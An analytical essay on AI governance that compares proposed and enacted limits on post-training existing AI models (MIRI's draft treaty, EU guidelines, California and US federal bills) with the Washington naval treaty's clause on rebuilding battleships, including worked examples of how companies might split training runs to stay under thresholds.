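The philosopher Toby Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, both showing scores on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition. The score rose from about 20 percent to 80 with 100 times more computation per answer, but only from about 33 percent to 66 with 100 times more reinforcement learning. Ord concluded that matching the first gain would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Extending the reinforcement learning trend exactly gives about 4,300 times, but on either figure, increasing computation per answer looks far more effective.

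Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that using more computation to answer is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already do. But it questions the size of the gap, because the charts have few points and no numbers on the computation axis. Training methods have also improved. Khatri and colleagues' method gained more than twice as much from each increase in computation as an earlier standard method.

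Letting a model think longer is expensive when many people use it. According to AI Futures Project, the version of o3 that OpenAI showed in December 2024 used about 100 times as much computation on one set of puzzles as the version it later sold. The group thinks the earlier version was too expensive to sell.

Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given AI ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, an OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens to score 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, a newer model needed about 5 million for the same score. Part of this saving came from training new models, so a strict training cap would probably slow the fall in price.

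### What the base model limits

A better base model usually gains more from the same post-training. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found this in models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Similarly, Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that the model did better after reinforcement learning when earlier training had made it better at predicting text.

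The best controlled evidence comes from chess. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on human games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Models that predicted human moves better after pre-training generally solved puzzles better after a given amount of reinforcement learning. But the best way to divide a budget between the two stages changed as the budget grew. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 percent to 32 percent.

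Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. The chess results support both sides. Reinforcement learning greatly improved the models' chance of solving a puzzle on the first try. But it hardly changed the larger models' chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 tries, which suggests they could already find most of those solutions. On hard puzzles, it also led the models to produce correct moves that they had almost never produced before, along with some wrong ones.

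Returns to reinforcement learning also diminish. Khatri and colleagues describe a model's success rate *R* after computation *C* with this formula:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) ÷ (1 + (*M* ÷ *C*)ᴮ)

Here *R*₀ is the starting rate, *A* is the ceiling, *M* is the amount of computation that yields half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. If *B* is 1, using ten times *M* yields 91 percent of the possible gain, and a hundred times *M* yields 99 percent. They fitted the formula to the first half of a run of 100,000 chip-hours, and it closely predicted the second half.

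The ceiling can rise, however. A larger base model raised it, and so did more precise arithmetic in one part of the model, which took it from 0.52 to 0.61 with the same base. A developer that could not train a bigger model could therefore still look for better methods, though nobody knows how much they would help.

AI Futures Project doubts that post-training can bring a model's general knowledge up to date, and thinks that enough further pre-training on recent text would in effect create a new base model. A search tool can supply recent facts, but the model still has to understand them.

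Many improvements are also narrow. Epoch AI found that reasoning brought essentially no benefit on about 10 percent of the tests it examined. Reasoning helped little with creative writing or guessing where a photograph was taken, and much more with mathematics. The tests favor tasks with clear answers, so the scores may overstate the benefit in ordinary work.

A narrow improvement can still matter for safety. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers connected GPT-4 to the web and laboratory equipment. Given a short instruction, the system could look up how to make a substance, write code for the laboratory robot and carry out the synthesis. Davidson and colleagues warn that further work of this kind could become useful for making weapons, even if the model improved at nothing else.

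## Rules on modifying existing AI models, compared with the naval clause

The closest AI counterpart to the reconstruction clause is in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The draft is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would ban large new training runs, let people keep using existing models, and limit further training of those models. No government has adopted the draft, and it calls its own numerical limits guesses.

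### The draft treaty's limit on post-training

Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It* would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³ FLOP. Governments would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to a new international agency before the runs began, and the agency could refuse or pause them. Smaller runs would need no approval.

*Article II* of If Anyone Builds It treats any training of a model created before the treaty as post-training. Otherwise a company could resume pre-training an old model and claim the larger limit. The article also sets a counting rule that stops developers from lowering their totals by using less precise arithmetic.

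The draft sets a separate limit on modifications because the strongest models already exist. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's longer version of the draft, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these models, so governments could not stop people from using them. MIRI thinks governments could still stop people from making large modifications.

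The website version lets a run go ahead if the agency neither responds nor asks for more time within 30 days. The longer version, an agreement between the United States and China, would require inspectors from both countries to approve each run in writing. It would also limit runs above 10²² FLOP to a list of approved training techniques.

Both versions also restrict research. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII* would control or ban improvements to the methods for creating leading models that would make those models more capable or efficient. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that better algorithms and hardware lower the computation needed for a dangerous model, so a limit on training runs would not be enough. The longer version cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that rate held for post-training, then about two years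 from now 10²³ FLOP would achieve what 10²⁴ achieves today.

The definition of those methods excludes any that do not change a model's parameters, such as prompting. A company could therefore keep looking for better prompts, and probably for better software around the model. A strict reader could object that Article I forbids any activity that materially advances toward superintelligence. A similar disagreement arose over whether the naval clause's opening words applied independently of its list of forbidden changes.

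In its articles on training and chips, MIRI's draft cites the Washington treaty as a precedent for inventories and for setting a limit below the current maximum. A footnote adds that the treaty named the ships to be scrapped. None of these citations concerns the rules on refits. Unlike the naval treaty, the draft would not make anyone scrap what they already have by deleting a model, and it would require an inventory of AI chips but not of models. A model already above 10²⁴ FLOP could be kept, as the *Hood* was, despite being over the limit.

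### Laws that create duties

European and American laws also use computation thresholds. Developers who cross one may still train the model, but they take on duties such as testing it or reporting serious incidents.

According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the European Union's AI Act counts computation from all activities meant to improve a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and the creation of artificial training data. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on the duties of a provider for its changes if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it has to use a third of a fixed threshold instead.

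California's Senate Bill 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, the total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. More than a year after the law passed, California is still deciding how to implement it, as *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) discusses. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

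An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would instead have treated a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations as a separate covered model, and one fine-tuned with less as only a "derivative" of the original. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. It was an unusually direct attempt to define when a rebuilt item becomes a new one, which the naval treaty left open.

### Federal proposals in late 2026

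Three proposals to regulate the most advanced models were pending in Congress in early December 2026. The oldest was the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the original bill set duties, including independent audits and incident reports, that varied with the developer's size.

Its main provisions came from a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* explains that the draft covered developers that had used 10²⁶ operations in total training, including fine-tuning, and had at least $50 million in revenue the year before. The draft therefore counted later training toward a threshold, as California does.

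*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with the two newer proposals. The revised act has no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. How much this restricted upgrades would depend on whether a modified model counted as a new release.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that directly addresses the pace of improvement. It would let the Commerce Department's AI standards center require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. A limit on capabilities could cover improvements from new software as well as from training. The sponsors released an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*,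 2026) and later a discussion draft. Most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

| Rule | Status | Treatment of later training | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | Proposal by private authors | Limit of 10²³ FLOP per run | Ban |
| EU guidelines | Issued in 2025 | Tested against a third of the original | Duties for the modifier |
| California SB 53 | Law | Added to the original, with a threshold of 10²⁶ | Duties |
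| California SB 1047 | Vetoed | New covered model above 3 × 10²⁵ | Duties |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Included in a total of 10²⁶ | Duties |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Regulator could limit growth in capabilities or inputs | Possible cap |

### Ten runs on one model

Suppose a company has a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and gives it ten post-training runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP each. The runs add 9 × 10²³ FLOP, or 90 percent of the original training compute, bringing the total to 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

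| Rule | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ per run | 9 × 10²² each time | All ten runs are within the limit |
| 10²³ for all later training | 9 × 10²², then 1.8 × 10²³ | The second run breaks the limit |
| One third, each run alone | 9 percent of the original | No run passes the test |
| One third, all runs together | 27 percent after three runs, 36 percent after four | The fourth run passes the test |
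| California's 10²⁶ total | 1.9 × 10²⁴ at the end | No duties |

Exceeding either 10²³ limit would be illegal, while exceeding the one-third threshold would only give the modifier new duties. Measuring each run alone would also let the baseline grow. If the company compared each run with all the training before it, the first would add 9 percent and the tenth about 5 percent, so no run would ever reach one-third.

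The draft treaty uses the per-run limit in the first row. Each of the ten runs is above 10²² FLOP, so the company's government would still have to report it in advance. Inspectors could refuse the second run if they thought it was part of a larger one. They might argue that all ten runs were a single "computational process," the term the draft uses to define a training run. But an important limit would then depend on the inspectors' judgment.

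The company could avoid this review with smaller runs. A hundred runs of 9.9 × 10²¹ FLOP would add even more computation in total, and the draft would not require the company to report any of them. But the largest group of chips that the draft leaves unmonitored has the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100s, and by MIRI's figures it would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. A larger facility would be much faster, but its operator would have to accept continuous monitoring.

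MIRI may have meant the limit to apply to all later training combined. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that people could post-train existing models "up to" the threshold, which could mean the computation in one run or the total across runs. The naval clause was similarly unclear about whether a second reconstruction would get its own allowance or share the first one's. Drafters of an AI agreement could fix this by limiting the total computation used to train a model after the agreement takes effect.

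Even a cumulative limit would need a rule about copies. The company could make ten copies of the model, give each copy one training run on a different subject, and write a program that sent each question to the most suitable copy. No copy would have received more than 9 × 10²² FLOP, but users would benefit from all ten runs. To prevent this, the limit would have to apply to the combined training of all models descended from the same original.

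### The naval clause and the AI rules compared

The naval clause allowed reconstruction only for defense against aircraft and submarines. An equivalent AI rule would allow further training only if it made a model safer. This rule would have the same problem the naval clause had with deck armor, which stopped shells as well as bombs. For example, training a model to notice its own mistakes could make it less likely to cause an accident but could also let it finish harder tasks.

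*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests requiring AI companies to devote a minimum share of their computation, perhaps 25 percent, to safety work. Companies would have to publish all the code and results from this work, with limited exceptions, so auditors would not have to decide whether a project was really about safety. A company that used this share to make its models more capable would be giving its methods to its competitors.

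A rule about purpose can work, though. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre consider the ban on lasers designed to blind people successful so far, and that ban depends on what a laser is for rather than how powerful it is. But they argue that governments most readily give up weapons that are not especially valuable, and companies and governments have much more to gain from better AI models than armies had from blinding lasers.

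A size limit may make a purpose test unnecessary for small repairs. The draft treaty would allow the 6 × 10²¹ FLOP fine-tuning run described earlier for any purpose and without a report.

The draft would allow post-training runs of up to 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the largest new training run it would permit. The naval allowance of 3,000 tons was a similar share, 9 percent, of the 35,000-ton limit on new battleships, and it was 7 to 14 percent of the rated tonnage of most retained ships. But many existing AI models were trained with far more compute than the draft would allow for new ones, so 10²³ FLOP is a much smaller share of their training. The table uses MIRI's estimates for the named models.

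| Model | Original training (FLOP) | 10²³ as a share |
|---|---|---|
| A new model at the draft's limit | 10²⁴ | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2% |
| A model at California's threshold | 10²⁶ | 0.1% |

The share is also a poor guide to how much a model would improve. Some enhancements that cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training improved models as much as a fivefold increase in training would have, so even 0.1 percent could matter. Adding 30 tons of steel to a battleship could not have made it five times as effective.

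A navy needed a reliable starting weight to apply the 3,000-ton limit. The draft's fixed limit for AI has the advantage of needing no baseline, because a developer can count the computation in a post-training run without knowing anything about the original training. The European one-third test does require knowing how much computation the original training used, which companies often keep secret.

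The AI rules still need to specify which computation counts. In reinforcement learning, the developer may train on only the best of a model's attempts. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating it, so a developer that keeps a tenth of the attempts uses 0.3 operations on training for every operation used to generate attempts, excluding any grading. Counting only the training would leave out more than three quarters of the computation. The European law avoids part of this problem by also counting the computation used to create artificial training data.

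The naval clause also listed forbidden changes, such as larger guns, and navies disagreed about changes that weren't on the list. For training runs above 10²² FLOP, MIRI's longer draft instead lists approved techniques and forbids all others. This makes the status of new techniques clear, but it would not stop a company from using an approved technique to teach a model something dangerous.

A closer equivalent to the ban on larger guns would be a ban on particular abilities, such as designing biological weapons. MIRI would prefer to limit abilities directly but argues that nobody can reliably predict them before training. This objection is weaker for upgrades because the starting model already exists. A regulator could test it, allow a small amount of training and test it again. Abilities would still be harder to check than guns, because tests can miss them, while a naval attaché could count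 guns in a photograph.

The naval clause made exceptions for France, Italy and HMS *Renown* by name. The draft treaty would instead let the agency make exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. This is fairer than favoring particular owners, but it gives the agency more discretion. In the version on the website, an exception needs a two-thirds vote of the agency's council, while in the longer version either the United States or China could veto one.

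The draft has no equivalent of the *Renown* exception for unfinished work. Suppose a company is halfway through a 10²⁶ FLOP training run when the treaty takes effect. If the partly trained model counts as one created before the treaty, the company can add only 10²³ FLOP in any further run. If it doesn't count as one, the whole run exceeds the limit for new training. Either way, the company would lose most of its investment, so it would have a strong reason to lobby for an exception, as Japan did for *Mutsu*.

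### Where the comparison breaks down

The Japanese navy had to rebuild *Kongo* and *Haruna* separately, at great cost, but a company that improves one AI model can copy the result to every computer that runs it. If the improved model becomes public, no government can reliably recall it. The effects of a single breach could therefore spread much further than those of an illegal refit. Copying also helps regulators, because a company can keep the earlier version and return to it if an upgrade proves dangerous.

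Upgrading an AI model can also be much faster than rebuilding a battleship. The second reconstruction of *Haruna* took 13 months, and the work on *Warspite* took about three years. At 30 percent of their peak speed, 1,000 H100 chips would perform 10²³ FLOP in about four days. MIRI estimates that 10²⁴ FLOP would cost around a million dollars, which implies about $100,000 for 10²³. A rival could see a battleship in a dockyard and had months to protest. An AI upgrade could take less time than the 30 days the website gives the agency to respond.

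Some improvements, such as better tools or longer thinking, need no training. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that models are therefore the wrong thing to regulate, since a system's abilities and risks increasingly also come from the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. Navies could similarly benefit from better crew training and aircraft spotting, but they still had to do most of the dockyard work.

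A company could also get around a limit on upgrades by having its strongest existing model write explanations, then training a smaller model on them with less than 10²⁴ FLOP. The new model would contain none of the old one's parameters, so it would not count as a modification. The draft's research limits and approved list might restrict the method, but the limit on post-training would not.

The AI draft does far more than the naval treaty to check compliance. Article VII would provide for inspectors and tamper-proof cameras in data centers, measurement of power use, and reruns of some declared work to check whether the operator described it honestly. Countries could also request inspections of suspected secret sites. The naval treaty had no comparable measures, but a breach was in some respects harder to hide, because a battleship with bigger guns eventually had to leave port and be seen.

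The number of parties could also be a problem. Five governments owned every ship the naval treaty listed, while thousands of people can modify a downloadable AI model. Lamberth and Scharre argue that arms control is easier when fewer countries have to agree. Limits on large groups of chips would reduce the number of people who could make big modifications, but many could still make small ones.

### Whether to limit upgrades

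MIRI wants a limit that leaves a wide margin, because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. It adds that a new technique could make fine-tuning much more productive with little warning. If governments capped only new models, companies would also have a stronger reason to look for such techniques.

Lifland and colleagues support a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, including those used only inside companies. They worry most about AI systems speeding up AI research, which could happen before the public saw the upgraded model. One way to enforce the pause would be to require companies to use all their computation to serve outside customers.

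They see the pause as a stopgap. A later version could reserve 70 percent of a company's computation for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety work, leaving only 5 percent for everything else, including training new models and improving old ones. Regulators would not have to decide whether a heavily modified model was new, because training and modification would use the same allowance.

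Another of their proposals would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The rule would need to specify whether further training restarted the nine-month wait. If it did, fixing a fault could make a model unavailable for research for nine months. If it did not, a company could keep improving an old model and use each new version immediately.

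Most critics of caps doubt that computation is the right thing to limit, and few of them discuss upgrades separately. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that a threshold should identify models for further scrutiny, since training computation is an imprecise guide to harm. Cravath's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) adds that more efficient training could make such thresholds less relevant. Both arguments are especially strong for post-training.

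These are good reasons not to rely on a FLOP limit alone, but weaker reasons to have no limit. A cap would miss improvements that need little computation but still stop those that need a lot. For example, 85 percent of the total computation for Cursor's Composer 2.5 came after the original open model was finished. A cumulative limit of a tenth of the original training computation would have ruled that out.

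A cap would also sacrifice some benefits of upgrades. MIRI acknowledges that setting its thresholds too low would waste a great deal of value. A model that a company could not retrain would keep its faults, as Schofield feared the old American battleships would. This is a strong argument for allowing small repairs, which the draft already does, but a weaker one for allowing unlimited training, because most repairs need only a small fraction of the computation that a large upgrade does.

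Current laws take a middle course, allowing upgrades but attaching duties to large ones. That makes sense if regulators can test an upgraded model before it does harm. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. But at the speeds above, a company could finish the ten runs in the earlier example in about five weeks, so the evaluators would have to test quickly or make the company wait between runs.
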